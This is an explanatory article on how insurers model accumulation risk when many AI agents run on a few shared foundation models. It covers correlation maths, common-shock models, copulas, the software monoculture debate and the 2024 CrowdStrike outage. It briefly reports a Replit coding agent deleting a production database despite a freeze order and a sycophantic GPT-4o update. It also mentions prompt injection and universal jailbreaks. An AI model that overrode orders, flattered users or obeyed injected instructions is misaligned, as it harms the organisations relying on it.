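# Accumulation risk when many AI agents share one underlying model

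## How insurers add up losses, and where independence comes in

Accumulation risk is the chance that one cause produces losses for many policyholders at once. For example, an insurer may hold ten thousand policies on houses along one coast, and a single hurricane can bring claims on most of them. Insurers have recently begun to apply the term to AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and take actions, such as editing files or moving money, with little human supervision. Thousands of organisations run their own agents, with different jobs and instructions, but most of these agents run on a handful of foundation models, the large general-purpose AI models that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train and rent to others. A fault in one of those models could therefore affect many organisations at once.

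Insurers usually forecast accident losses by multiplying how often accidents happen by how much each one costs. This works well enough for an average year, but the forecast for a bad year, the kind that bankrupts insurers, depends heavily on whether accidents happen independently of each other. Actuaries, who build these forecasts, tend to state the assumption of independence in one line and then rely on it for the rest of the calculation.

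### Counting losses and adding them up

The standard tool is the frequency-severity model. The actuary first picks a probability distribution for N, the number of incidents in a year, and then another for X, the cost of a single incident. The year's total loss S is the sum of the individual costs:

S = X1 + X2 + … + XN

The textbook chapter *Aggregate Loss Models* sets out the assumptions that make this sum manageable. Given the number of incidents, their costs are independent draws from the same distribution, so one expensive accident carries no information about the price of the next. The number of incidents is also independent of their cost, so a year with many accidents has no special tendency to be a year of dear ones. It follows that:

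- average of S = E(N) × E(X)
- variance of S = E(N) × Var(X) + Var(N) × E(X)²

E stands for the average and Var for the variance, a measure of spread whose square root is the standard deviation. The first part of the variance comes from random variation in the size of each loss, and the second from random variation in the number of losses.

Actuaries usually give N a Poisson distribution, which describes a count of rare events that arrive independently at a steady average rate. The variance of a Poisson count equals its average. If an insurer expects 20 incidents a year at exactly $50,000 each, the average total is $1 million and the standard deviation is about $224,000.

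Choosing a Poisson count also assumes that units fail independently, and for AI agents this assumption probably matters more than the others. A Poisson count arises when there are many separate units, each with a small chance of failing, and no failure affects another unit. If fifty units can fail together on the same morning, the variance formula still holds, but Var(N) is larger than the Poisson figure, and an actuary who used Poisson has understated the spread. *Aggregate Loss Models* also covers the individual risk model, which states the assumption explicitly. That model gives each contract its own loss, usually zero, and assumes those losses are independent.

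Losses can be independent without being similar. The Actuarial Community's *Aggregate Loss Models* (2021), a set of course slides, uses data from the Wisconsin Property Fund, which insured local government property. In 2010, 707 of the fund's 1,110 policyholders had no claims and one had 239. Among the 403 with claims, the median loss was about $9,400, but the average was about $91,000 because a few losses were very large, including one of $12.9 million. Frequency-severity models routinely handle this unevenness.

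### Why pooling works

*Pooling and Insurance*, a set of actuarial teaching notes, gives an example in which each person has a 1 percent chance of losing $10,000 in a year. The expected loss per person is $100, and the standard deviation is $995, almost ten times as large. For a pool of n such people, the expected total loss is n times $100. If the losses are independent, their variances add, so the variance of the total is n times that of one person. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so it grows only with the square root of n.

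| People in the pool | Expected total loss | Standard deviation of the total | Standard deviation as a share of the expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $995 | 995% |
| 100 | $10,000 | $9,950 | 99.5% |
| 10,000 | $1 million | $99,500 | 9.95% |
| 1,000,000 | $100 million | $995,000 | about 1% |

The expected loss per person is the same in every row. Only the uncertainty around it shrinks, and an insurer cares about this because it sets its prices in advance. As HMRC's *Economic basis of insurance*, a page from the British tax authority's insurance manual, explains, most insurers cannot go back to their policyholders for more money after a bad year, so they need a cushion of capital. Suppose thieves steal one car in ten each year. An insurer with ten cars on its books has about a one in four chance of two or more thefts, at least double the expected cost. With 100,000 cars and independent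 thefts, the chance of more than 10,200 is under 2 percent. (HMRC gives about 1 percent, which is slightly low.)

Insurers also use contracts to restrict their losses. A retention is the part of each loss that the policyholder bears first. A limit is the most that the insurer will pay. Reinsurance is insurance that insurers buy for themselves, often against many claims from one event. A limit protects an insurer well against one enormous claim, but much less well against a thousand moderate claims that arrive together, because each may stay below its own limit.

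Pooling reduces risk less when losses are not independent. For two equal risks, each with variance σ² and with correlation ρ between them, *Pooling and Insurance* shows that the variance of the average loss is σ²(1 + ρ)/2. Pooling therefore halves the variance when the correlation is zero and does not reduce it when the correlation is one. In a large pool, even a small correlation leaves some risk that adding members cannot remove. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) list independence of losses among six conditions for insurability, along with conditions such as a bounded maximum loss and an affordable premium. They compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and concluded that dependence on a few foundation models was the clearest case of a new insurability problem.

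### The same sum for AI agents

Forecasts of agent accidents follow the same pattern, multiplying the error rate per action by the number of actions and the average cost of an error. In an invented example, a company's agents perform two million actions a year, one action in 200,000 causes a loss, and the average loss is $8,000. The forecast for the year is ten incidents and $80,000 in losses. An insurer with a thousand such customers expects 10,000 incidents and $80 million in losses. If the incidents are independent, the standard deviation of the count is 100, or 1 percent of the expected number, so the insurer could predict the number of incidents closely.

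That 1 percent depends on the assumption of independence. All thousand customers may have taken the one-in-200,000 figure from tests of the same model. If an update to the model raises the rate to one in 20,000, incidents rise tenfold at every customer in the same week.

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) refine the basic sum in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. They start from severity times probability times usage, adjust for the system's design and sector, and add a separate charge for accumulation. Until actuarial tables for agents mature, they would estimate probability from each system's performance tests. For the worst severities, they would also use red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the system do damage. The group includes insurers, academics and AI researchers, and its lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial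 interest in this market.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) borrows its formula from credit risk. It multiplies the probability of a harmful action by its severity and by its "blast radius", meaning the records, accounts or money within the agent's reach. If each step carries a chance h of harm, the probability of at least one harmful action in T steps is 1 − (1 − h)^T. For small h, doubling the number of steps almost doubles this probability. (The paper describes the growth as faster than proportional, which the formula does not support.)

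*Insuring Every Action* (2026) sets a reserve for each tool call, meaning each time the agent uses an outside program. It contrasts this with cyber insurance models, which work by firm and by period and study accumulation at that level. A price per action seems useful for controlling one agent, but it doesn't estimate how many firms' agents will go wrong on the same day.

The inputs to all of these are weak. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) sets its severities by scenario because there is no systematic claims history for agents yet, and it uses outside loss records to check the size of losses but not their frequency. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) notes that the error rate is also hard to estimate, because developers test a system on thousands or perhaps millions of inputs, and after release it may receive billions. Forecasts of the worst failures from test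 results often hold up, but they can go wrong when real use contains a rare kind of input that the tests lacked. Firms that rely on tests of the same model will all have the same gap.

Independence is doubtful even within a single run of a single agent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) begins with the textbook case of independent steps. If each step is right 99 percent of the time, the chance of getting every step right falls below one half at 69 steps. Real agents can do better or worse than this because they recover from some errors and compound others. When SWE-agent, an early coding agent, ran on GPT-4, its edits eventually succeeded 90.5 percent of the time, but only 57.2 percent of the time after a failed edit. This kind of dependence makes one company's losses more uneven but doesn't link them to another company's, so an insurer with many customers can still average out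 this unevenness by pooling their losses.

*Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) builds a loss model for AI services on the assumption that users are independent, but it also identifies shocks that would break this assumption by hitting all users at once. A decline in model quality can increase the computing needed for every user's tasks. A successful prompt injection, an attack that hides malicious instructions in material the AI system reads, can spread through connected tools. If a vendor has agreed to bear its customers' liability, one type of failure can trigger payments on all its contracts together. Because such events have no loss history, the paper proposes calibrating them from cloud outages, software supply-chain incidents and faulty model releases.

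### What lies beneath a deployed agent

Whether two companies' agents fail together depends on which technologies they share. An agent is built from separate layers of technology, and organisations share some layers far more widely than others.

| Layer | What it supplies | Who shares it |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud | Computing, storage and networking | Customers of a few very large companies, including most AI firms |
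| Foundation model | The ability to read instructions, plan and choose actions | Every product that runs on that model |
| Agent framework | Software that connects the model to tools, memory and instructions | Everyone who adopts that framework |
| Tools | Payment systems, databases, customer records | Customers of the same vendor; some tools are private |
| The deployer's own set-up | Instructions, permissions, data and human checks | Normally one organisation |

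The bottom row of the table gives the main reason to expect some independence. Trout and colleagues point out that two systems on the same foundation model can fail in very different ways, depending on their safeguards, their instructions and the setting they work in. They cite a coding agent from the software company Replit that deleted a production database despite orders to freeze all changes. An accident like that fits the frequency-severity model quite well because it has a cost, adds one to the count, and need not coincide with anyone else's accident.

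The deployer's setup protects against some shared faults but not others. Strict permissions will stop an agent from moving money however badly the model behaves, but they don't help if the model is offline.

Generated code is a less obvious shared layer. Jia, Eling and Wang (2025), in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, warn that security flaws in code written by a model could have effects similar to a failure of critical infrastructure. The code keeps running after the model has finished writing it, sometimes in products that contain no AI.

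### Three sources of accumulation

Insurers call it accumulation when exposure to one cause of loss builds up across many policies that look separate. Trout and colleagues sort the sources of accumulation for AI agents into three types.

A single point of failure is a provider or component whose failure harms everything that depends on it, as in the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024. An AI example is OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o, which simultaneously made the model more agreeable for everyone on the updated version. OpenAI withdrew the update a week later because many users found it sycophantic.

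Correlation here refers to separate deployments suffering losses from a common outside trigger. For example, if an appeal court widens liability for AI errors, expected claims rise for every insured company in its jurisdiction, whichever model each one uses.

Systemic risk arises from interaction between agents. Trading algorithms have caused flash crashes this way. Each program sells when prices fall, which pushes prices lower and leads the other programs to sell. Agents from different firms could do something similar when they buy from or negotiate with each other. As of July 2026, Trout and colleagues knew of no multi-agent episode that had lasted long or caused catastrophic losses. They guessed that no more than fifty people worldwide study the problem full-time, so the absence of known cases is only modestly reassuring.

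The labels overlap somewhat. A flaw in the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, is classed as correlation in their scheme, but one could just as well call the protocol a single point of failure.

Concentration means that many organisations depend on the same provider, model or infrastructure. With enough data, one could measure it by counting who buys from whom. It differs from correlation, which in its ordinary, broader sense means a tendency to fail together for any reason.

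A thousand companies might use one model for different jobs and make their everyday mistakes on different days. Their risk is then heavily concentrated in one model, but their losses have little correlation unless the model goes down. Losses can also be correlated when companies use different providers. Researchers have demonstrated universal jailbreaks, which are inputs that get past the safeguards of many different models, although so far only as proofs of concept. Companies with different providers could then suffer the same attack. A backup model from a second provider protects a firm against an outage, but it protects against the jailbreak only if it lacks the same weakness, which someone has to check by testing both models.

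## Theory: what a shared cause does to the total loss

The formula for two equal risks extends to any number of AI deployments. A deployment is one organisation's use of an agent, with its own instructions, permissions and data. Suppose an insurer covers n deployments, each with the same probability p of causing a loss this year. Each deployment scores 1 if it causes a loss and 0 if it doesn't, and the number of failures, N, is the sum of the scores. The average of N is np however closely the deployments are linked, and the links change only the spread around that average.

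### Variance in a large pool

Each score has variance p(1 − p). The variance of a sum equals the individual variances added together, plus the covariance of every pair, which measures how far two scores move together. Counting each pair in both orders, there are n(n − 1) pairs. If they all have the same correlation r, each one contributes r × p(1 − p), so:

Var(N) = np(1 − p) + n(n − 1) × r × p(1 − p) = np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)r]

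When r is zero, the bracket equals one and the variance is close to the Poisson figure. When r is positive, the bracket grows with the pool. The standard deviation then rises almost in proportion to n, just as the expected number of failures does, so the ratio between them stops falling. In a very large pool it settles at √(r(1 − p)/p). With p at 1 percent, the standard deviation as a share of the expected number of failures is:

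| Deployments | Independent (r = 0) | Slightly correlated (r = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5% | 140% |
| 10,000 | 9.95% | 100% |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 99.5% |

An insurer that grows from 10,000 correlated deployments to a million has gained almost nothing in predictability.

A correlation of 0.01 is negligible between two customers. If one fails, the chance that the other fails in the same year rises from 1 percent to about 2 percent, which nobody would notice by comparing their records. But 10,000 deployments form about 50 million pairs, and the small covariances add up. In a pool of that size, a correlation of only 0.0001 doubles the variance of the total loss.

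### Ten thousand deployments, three ways

In this invented example, an insurer covers 10,000 deployments, each with a 1 percent annual chance of a $1 million loss. The expected total loss is $100 million a year in all three cases below, which differ only in the source of the 1 percent chance.

In case A, all failures are independent. In case B, a serious fault in a shared component has a 1 percent chance of occurring each year and hits a tenth of the deployments. This adds 0.1 percentage points to each deployment's risk (1 percent times one tenth), and independent failures account for the other 0.9. In case C, the shared fault has only a 0.1 percent chance of occurring each year but hits every deployment. It also adds 0.1 percentage points, so a customer looking only at its own risk could not tell B from C.

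The table gives two measures of a bad year. The 1-in-200-year loss, a common standard for insurers' capital, is the amount that a year's losses have a 0.5 percent chance of exceeding. The last column gives the average loss across the worst 0.5 percent of years.

| Case | Shared event | r | Standard deviation | 1-in-200-year loss | Average of the worst 0.5% of years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | 0 | $10 million | $127 million | $130 million |
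| B | 1% a year, hits a tenth | 0.01 | $99 million | $1.08 billion | $1.09 billion |
| C | 0.1% a year, hits all | 0.10 | $313 million | $116 million | $2.1 billion |

In case B, about 90 deployments fail in a year without the event. In a year with it, 1,000 fail together and about 81 of the others fail for unrelated reasons. Event years are 1 percent of all years, so the worst 0.5 percent are all event years, and the 1-in-200-year loss is about $1.08 billion. The shared event causes only a tenth of the expected losses but about 99 percent of the variance. An actuary who studied the ordinary incidents and ignored the event would forecast those incidents very well, but they have little effect on how much capital is needed.

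Case C has the largest standard deviation and the smallest 1-in-200-year loss. Its event causes a $10 billion loss, but only in one year in a thousand, so the 1-in-200-year loss is that of an ordinary year. Losses in ordinary years are slightly smaller than in case A because fewer deployments fail independently. An insurer that moved from A to C would report that its 1-in-200-year loss had fallen by $11 million, even though it had taken on a one-in-a-thousand chance of bankruptcy. The insurer could detect this risk by averaging losses over the worst years or by using a longer return period.

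A short approximation explains the difference between B and C. If an event has annual probability q and hits a share f of deployments, it adds q × f to each deployment's risk, and the correlation is roughly:

r ≈ q × f² / p

The share is squared because the fault has to hit both members of a pair. Cases B and C have the same q × f, but f is ten times larger in C, so r is too. When two faults contribute equally to the average loss, a rare one that reaches everyone adds more to the variance than a common one that reaches a few.

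Case B is also almost exactly what case C becomes if the insurer diversifies. Suppose it spreads its 10,000 deployments evenly over ten foundation models, each with an independent 0.1 percent chance of a total failure. One of the models then fails in about one year in a hundred, and a tenth of the deployments fail with it. Diversifying reduces the loss per event from $10 billion to about $1 billion and cuts the standard deviation by two-thirds. But it also raises the 1-in-200-year loss ninefold, so a regulator who looked only at that figure would penalise the insurer for diversifying.

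Past losses are little help in choosing between the cases. An insurer in case B has a 90 percent chance of going ten years without the event, and one in case C has a 99 percent chance. Without the event, the insurer's records in either case would show about 90 scattered incidents a year and no sign of correlation.

### When nobody knows the rate

The events in B and C are common shocks, which are single random events that cause losses in many units at the same time. Losses can also be correlated without any such event, because all the deployments share a failure rate that nobody knows exactly. This second source of correlation is called shared rate uncertainty. For example, if the insurer took its 1 percent from tests of a model that every customer uses, and the true figure is 2 percent, it has underestimated the failure rate for every customer at once.

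To put it in the loss model, let m be the expected number of incidents, and multiply the rate of every deployment by the same unknown factor. The factor has an average of 1 and a coefficient of variation c, meaning its standard deviation divided by its average. Once the factor is known, the count is Poisson, with variance equal to its average. The total variance is the average of that Poisson variance, which is m, plus the variance that comes from the factor itself, which is m²c²:

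Var(N) = m + m²c²

With m = 100 and c = 0.5, the variance is 2,600 and the standard deviation is about 51, compared with 10 if the insurer knew the rate. If each loss is $1 million, the standard deviation of the total is about $51 million. If the factor follows a gamma distribution, a common choice for unknown rates, the 1-in-200-year loss is roughly $280 million. This is more than double the figure for independent losses but well below the billion dollars in case B.

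Life insurers have long had a similar problem, since an unexpected change in mortality affects all their customers. *Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance* (2022) classes both random changes in mortality rates and cyber losses from shared software as "systematic" risks, and suggests modelling them through common risk factors. It separates them from "idiosyncratic" risks, such as an internal error at one firm, and from "systemic" risks, which spread by contagion through a network.

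Common shocks and shared rate uncertainty would look different in a record of incidents. A shock appears as a large number of claims with the same date and cause, without earlier signs. A wrong rate changes how often claims arrive, without concentrating them on one day. In the example, the insurer expects about two claims a week. If the true rate is double, it gets about four a week, from different firms and perhaps with different immediate causes. After three months it has about 50 claims instead of the expected 25, a gap that chance would very rarely produce.

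An insurer can therefore reduce shared rate uncertainty by observing incidents. Under the gamma assumption, a year with 100 incidents reduces c from 0.5 to about 0.1, and the insurer can reprice its policies at renewal. But it learns very little from a quiet year about a shock that comes once in a century or a millennium. The model behind AI agents also keeps changing, and each new version may have a new error rate, so the insurer may have to start learning again several times within one policy year.

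Some events fall in between, such as an update that raises the error rate tenfold for one week before the developer withdraws it. In this example, that would add only about 17 incidents. Insurers can't distinguish such an episode from bad luck or a slightly higher rate all year using annual totals alone. They also need each incident's date, model version and cause.

### Beta factors and common shocks

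Nuclear engineers have dealt for decades with common-cause failure, in which several systems fail because of one shared cause. Reactors have backup pumps, valves and generators, and the case for their safety depends on the backups not all failing together. If a plant has three pumps that fail independently, each with a 1 percent chance of failing when needed, the chance that all three fail is one in a million.

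The beta-factor model attributes a fraction β of each component's failure probability to causes that disable every component in the group at once, and treats the remaining 1 − β as independent. If each of three pumps fails once in a hundred demands and β is 10 percent, all three fail together about once in a thousand demands, compared with once in a million if their failures were independent. Adding more pumps barely helps, because the shared cause disables them too.

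Case C is a beta-factor model with β of one tenth, and when failures are rare, β is close to the correlation r. The beta-factor model is appealing because it needs only one extra number. Its main assumption is that a shared cause affects either every deployment or none. This suits an outage of an AI model that no customer can replace, but it cannot represent case B, where the fault reaches a tenth of deployments.

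The binomial failure rate model relaxes this assumption. Shocks arrive at some rate, and each shock causes each component to fail with a fixed probability, independently of the others. The model can also include "lethal" shocks that disable everything. Kelly and Hemphill tested several methods on simulated data that imitated the sparse records of nuclear plants. The binomial failure rate estimators did best when common-cause failures were extremely unlikely, but they could understate the danger if real failures did not follow the model. The beta-factor method erred on the side of caution. Records for AI agents are even sparser, so it seems better to start with the beta-factor method and then ask how many deployments a given fault could reach.

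The Marshall-Olkin model, which the statisticians Albert Marshall and Ingram Olkin published in 1967, makes that question explicit. Shocks of different types arrive at random, each type at its own constant rate and independently of the rest. Each type has a list of the units it destroys. For two units, let λ1 be the rate of shocks that hit only the first, λ2 the rate for only the second, and λ12 the rate of shocks that hit both. The probability that the first unit survives beyond time s and the second beyond time t is:

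exp(−λ1 s − λ2 t − λ12 max(s, t))

Each unit's lifetime is exponentially distributed, but the probability that both units fail at the same instant is λ12 / (λ1 + λ2 + λ12).

With 10,000 deployments, there are far too many possible lists to give each one a rate. Modelers can shorten the task by using one type of shock for each foundation model, agent framework and cloud provider, the layers of technology beneath an agent. In an invented example, a deployment's 1 percent annual risk consists of 0.8 percentage points from its own set-up, 0.1 from its foundation model, 0.06 from its framework and 0.04 from its cloud. For small risks, the correlation between two deployments is roughly the risk they share divided by the total. It is about 0.2 for two deployments that share all three layers, 0.1 if they share only the model and 0.04 if they share only the cloud.

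This makes the model attractive for accumulation, because an insurer can specify much of it by asking customers what they use. But its assumptions are strong. It treats shocks as independent, although a cloud failure may well also take down a foundation model, and it leaves out contagion between deployments. In its original form, a unit that fails stays failed, whereas an agent usually resumes running after an outage. A model of annual claims would therefore count the shocks and attach a cost to each.

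### Copulas and the tail

Unlike the models above, which start from a cause, copulas start from the data. A copula is a function that joins separate probability distributions into a joint one, so an actuary can choose each deployment's failure probability first and the dependence between failures afterwards. In the usual set-up, each deployment has a hidden score and fails when that score drops below a threshold. The copula determines how the scores depend on one another.

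The Gaussian copula uses normally distributed scores and needs only a correlation for each pair. It has no tail dependence, which means that for any correlation below one, the probability that one deployment's score is in its worst 1 percent, given that another's is, shrinks to zero as the cutoff moves to 0.1 percent, 0.01 percent and so on. The Student t copula, in which one random factor scales all the scores up or down together, keeps this probability above zero. The Clayton copula does too, but only for low scores.

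The choice matters a great deal even when every model agrees about pairs. Fit a Gaussian copula to case C, so that each deployment still has a 1 percent chance of failing and each pair still has a correlation of 0.10. The variance formula depends on nothing else, so the standard deviation is still $313 million. The bad years, though, are very different:

| | Common shock (case C) | Gaussian copula |
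|---|---|---|
| 1-in-200-year loss | $116 million | $2.1 billion |
| 1-in-2,000-year loss | $10 billion | $4.4 billion |
| Chance that over 99% of deployments fail | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a billion |

The Gaussian copula spreads the loss from one rare disaster over a range of fairly bad years, so its loss estimate is much too high at the shorter return period and far too low at the longer one.

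Chen (2026) proves a general version of this for groups of AI models in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* Chen assumes that every model is wrong on a fraction π of questions, the same ones for all models, and that on the rest each model errs independently with probability α. The chance that all m models are wrong is then π + (1 − π)α^m. As m grows, this falls towards π, whereas under a Gaussian copula with the same error rates and pairwise correlations it falls towards zero. The two probabilities are equal when m = 2, but their ratio grows without limit as m increases.

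A natural response is to use a copula with tail dependence, but Chen's simulations suggest this is not enough. With data from a Clayton copula, the Gaussian method understated the chance of total failure by a factor of about four in a group of 53. With data from a common shock that occurred 5 percent of the time, it understated the chance by a factor of more than ten million. Gradual dependence in the tail shows up in the pairwise correlation, at least partly, so the Gaussian model absorbs some of it. A rare event that takes out everything scarcely does. (Chen also measured how often real models all fail on the same question, and found it happened more often than a fitted Gaussian copula predicted.)

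### Why pairwise correlation cannot settle the matter

Three agents are enough to show that the problem is one of principle. Suppose a company runs three agents as backups for one another, and records their failures over 1,000 days. Here are two possible records:

| Days on which | Record 1 | Record 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All three fail | 20 | 0 |
| Exactly two fail | 0 | 60 (20 for each pair) |
| Exactly one fails | 240 (80 for each agent) | 180 (60 for each agent) |
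| None fails | 740 | 760 |

In both records, each agent fails on 100 days, or 10 percent of the time, and each pair of agents fails together on 20 days, so every pairwise correlation is 0.11. But a company with the first record has 20 days with no working agent, while a company with the second has at least one working every day.

These companies have identical failure rates and pairwise correlations, so no calculation from those numbers alone could tell them apart. Chen states the result for any group of three or more and notes that the mathematics is classical. An insurer that wants the chance of a total failure has to estimate it directly, either by counting how often everything fails or by studying what could cause that. Counting is easy when the failures are wrong answers to test questions, but for an event that comes once in a thousand years, the insurer has to study the causes.

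### Correlation inside a firm and between firms

Cyber-insurers encountered much of this in the early 2000s, when worms such as MS-Blaster and Sasser infected millions of Windows computers. The Mydoom virus reached about a million machines within five days. In *Models and Measures for Correlation in Cyber-Insurance*, Böhme and Kataria (2006) distinguished two kinds of correlation that affect the market differently. Internal correlation is the tendency of computers within one firm to fail together, and global correlation is the same tendency across firms.

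Internal correlation makes firms want insurance. A company with 100 computers that fail independently, each with a 1 percent annual chance, loses about one a year and can budget for it. If all 100 fail together once in a century, the expected loss is the same, but the company may not survive the year it happens. Global correlation makes insurers charge more or hesitate to sell, because they need capital for years when many customers claim. Böhme and Kataria's companion paper, *On the Limits of Cyber-Insurance* (2006), combines the two effects to examine when a market can exist.

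Their answer, as summarised by Woods and Simpson (2018) in *Monte Carlo Methods to Investigate How Aggregated Cyber Insurance Claims Data Impacts Security Investments*, is that insurance best suits risks with high internal and low global correlation. An insider attack, for example, can do great damage throughout one firm, but there is no reason for it to coincide with an attack at another. Worms have high correlation of both kinds.

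For AI agents, a badly set permission that affects every department of one company resembles the insider attack, while a fault in the foundation model resembles the worm. If a company uses the same agent throughout its business, a model fault could stop all of its work at once. The company therefore has good reason to buy cover, but its insurer has as much reason to hesitate, because thousands of other customers may claim in the same week.

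Böhme and Kataria also tried to measure the correlation, which earlier writers had mostly taken for granted. They fitted two models to records from a honeynet, a network of decoy computers that attract and log attacks. In the beta-binomial model, a form of shared rate uncertainty, all units share a failure probability that is itself random. In the one-factor model, a hidden common variable makes all units more or less likely to fail. They acknowledged that their estimates were rough. Decoys also record attacks rather than losses, and similar attacks on two firms cause similar losses only if their defences are equally weak.

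Woods and Simpson suggest that diversity also helps an insurer learn from claims. They simulated four insured firms facing an attacker who always exploits the cheapest unguarded weakness, and let the insurer pass on what it learned from claims. Sharing this information could raise every firm's revenue, but only if the firms had different defences. When they all have the same set-up, the insurer learns little from the second claim that it did not learn from the first. The simulation gives every firm the same underlying weaknesses and lets the insurer dictate defences. Both assumptions make the information more valuable than it would be in practice.

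### The software monoculture debate

*CyberInsecurity* (2003), a report by Dan Geer, Bruce Schneier and other security researchers, is the best-known argument that shared software is dangerous in itself. It criticized the dominance of Microsoft Windows. If nearly every computer runs the same operating system, one flaw exposes nearly all of them, much as one disease could destroy Ireland's genetically identical potatoes in the 1840s. Geer lost his job as chief technology officer of the security firm @Stake, which did business with Microsoft, although both companies denied that Microsoft was involved, according to *Security Experts Debate Danger of Computing Monoculture* (Fisher, 2004).

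Geer saw the danger in the share of machines that one flaw could reach, which is f in the approximation above, so the argument does not depend on Microsoft's products being unusually bad. In InternetNews' *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing*, an analyst named Gartenberg objected that any popular system attracts attackers, so users who moved to the alternatives would bring the attacks with them. Geer largely agreed, and had said that a monoculture of Linux would be just as bad.

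Schneier later found faults in the argument in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010). The most important is that computers with the same operating system are less alike than potatoes, because they have different firewalls, antivirus programs, settings and updates. The Storm worm infected between one and ten million of more than a billion possible victims, or at most about 1 percent. Because f is squared, reducing the share of deployments hit by the event in case B from 10 percent to 1 percent would lower the correlation from 0.01 to about 0.0001, and the standard deviation from $99 million to about $14 million.

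Deployers set up their AI agents differently, which should likewise keep f small when a model starts to behave badly. But in an outage, f may be close to one among customers without a backup.

Diversity also costs money. An organisation that runs two systems needs expertise in both, and Schneier thinks one system locked down by experts is much safer than two configured by less expert staff. In the formula, diversity lowers r but may raise p. A little diversity also doesn't achieve much. If the deployments in case C are split between two equally reliable models, the standard deviation falls from $313 million to about $222 million. A total failure of one model now costs $5 billion instead of $10 billion, but it is twice as likely that one of the models will fail.

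Bradner (2004) considered an organisation that ran operating systems from ten vendors with no shared code, so that a flaw would threaten only about a tenth of its machines. Bradner objected that nobody could find ten such vendors, or even more than three, and so the monoculture argument was "accurate but irrelevant". Buyers of foundation models have somewhat more choice. But the calculation for ten models above assumed independent faults, and a weakness common to several providers, such as a universal jailbreak, would break that assumption.

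In the debate that Fisher describes, Scott Charney, then Microsoft's chief security strategist, made a different argument against the idea. The Slammer worm reached well under 1 percent of the computers online, but at its peak its traffic measurably slowed the network. If so few machines can do so much harm, Charney argued, the world would need millions of operating systems, not two. This is a good point about contagion and congestion, which harm people who don't use the faulty product. It is a weaker answer to the original worry, because a flaw that stops a machine from working harms that machine's owner, and more owners have the flawed machine in a monoculture.

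Charney also thought that customers should choose for themselves and not have diversity forced on them. Freedom to Tinker (2004), a technology policy blog, explained why their choices might go wrong. People who adopt a popular product accept a "monoculture penalty", the extra risk of attack that comes with popularity, in exchange for compatibility with everyone else. This may make sense for each of them, but every new user also raises the penalty for existing users and has no reason to take that into account, so too many people may adopt the product. In case C, one more deployment on the shared model adds about 2,000 times as much variance to the insurer's pool as the deployment has by itself.

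Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, argue that combining a monoculture with automated diversity is a sensible defence that keeps much of the monoculture's convenience. For example, an operating system can arrange its memory differently on each computer, so that users and administrators see the same product but an attack written for one machine may fail on the next. A hosted foundation model is harder to vary in this way because the provider normally runs identical copies for all customers. The variation has to come from the software around the model, and a fault in the model itself would still reach everyone who uses it.

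## A loss event on record: the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

On Friday 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to its customers' computers, and about 8.5 million Windows machines crashed. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals, banks and shops lost the use of their computers on the same day. In terms of the loss models above, this was a common shock. It involved no AI agents, but there is a public account of the cause, and several estimates of the cost can be compared with two years of claims and lawsuits.

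### How one file crashed the machines

CrowdStrike's main product, Falcon, runs a program called a sensor on each computer to look for signs of an attack. Part of the sensor runs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. An error there can crash the whole computer, whereas an error in an ordinary program usually crashes only that program.

CrowdStrike released new versions of its Falcon sensor first to its own staff, then to early adopters and finally to everyone else. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. CrowdStrike skipped these stages for small files of detection rules so that sensors could quickly recognise new methods of attack.

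CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the outage to a February 2024 sensor version that introduced a new type of rule. The definition of this type listed 21 input fields, the pieces of information that a rule could check, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. Nobody noticed the mismatch because CrowdStrike's 12 automated test cases and the first four rules of this type all had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard accepts any value, so the sensor never had to look one up, and the four rules worked normally in March and April.

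On 19 July the company released two more rules, one of which specified a value for the 21st field. The software that checks rules before release also assumed 21 inputs, so it approved the rule. On customers' machines, the sensor tried to read the 21st item in a list of 20, read memory beyond the end of the list, and crashed Windows.

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27, according to the timeline in its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). Computers that were offline during those 78 minutes were unaffected, as were all Mac and Linux machines. In *CrowdStrike Disruption* (2024), the actuary Anthony Cappelletti recalls finding a crashed work computer the following Monday, and notes that shutting it down the previous Thursday evening would have prevented the crash.

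CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file in little more than an hour, but this did little for machines that already had it. The sensor loads early when Windows starts, so many computers crashed again before they could download the corrected file. Restarting sometimes worked, especially on a wired connection. Otherwise someone had to start the machine in a restricted mode and delete the file, and if the disk was encrypted they might also need a recovery key. CrowdStrike introduced automated repairs on 22 July, but some customers needed ten days to recover. About 97 percent of the company's Windows sensors were back online by 24 July and 99 percent by 29 July, which is within the normal weekly variation.

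Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) puts the number of affected devices at 8.5 million, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines. Guy Carpenter's *Unveiling the Global Impact of CrowdStrike Event* (2024) estimates that the outage affected less than 1 percent of companies with cyber insurance. But it affected about a quarter of the 500 largest American companies, including all six airlines in that group. The share of policyholders that a shared fault reaches (f in the formulas above) therefore depends heavily on whom an insurer covers.

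### Estimates of the loss

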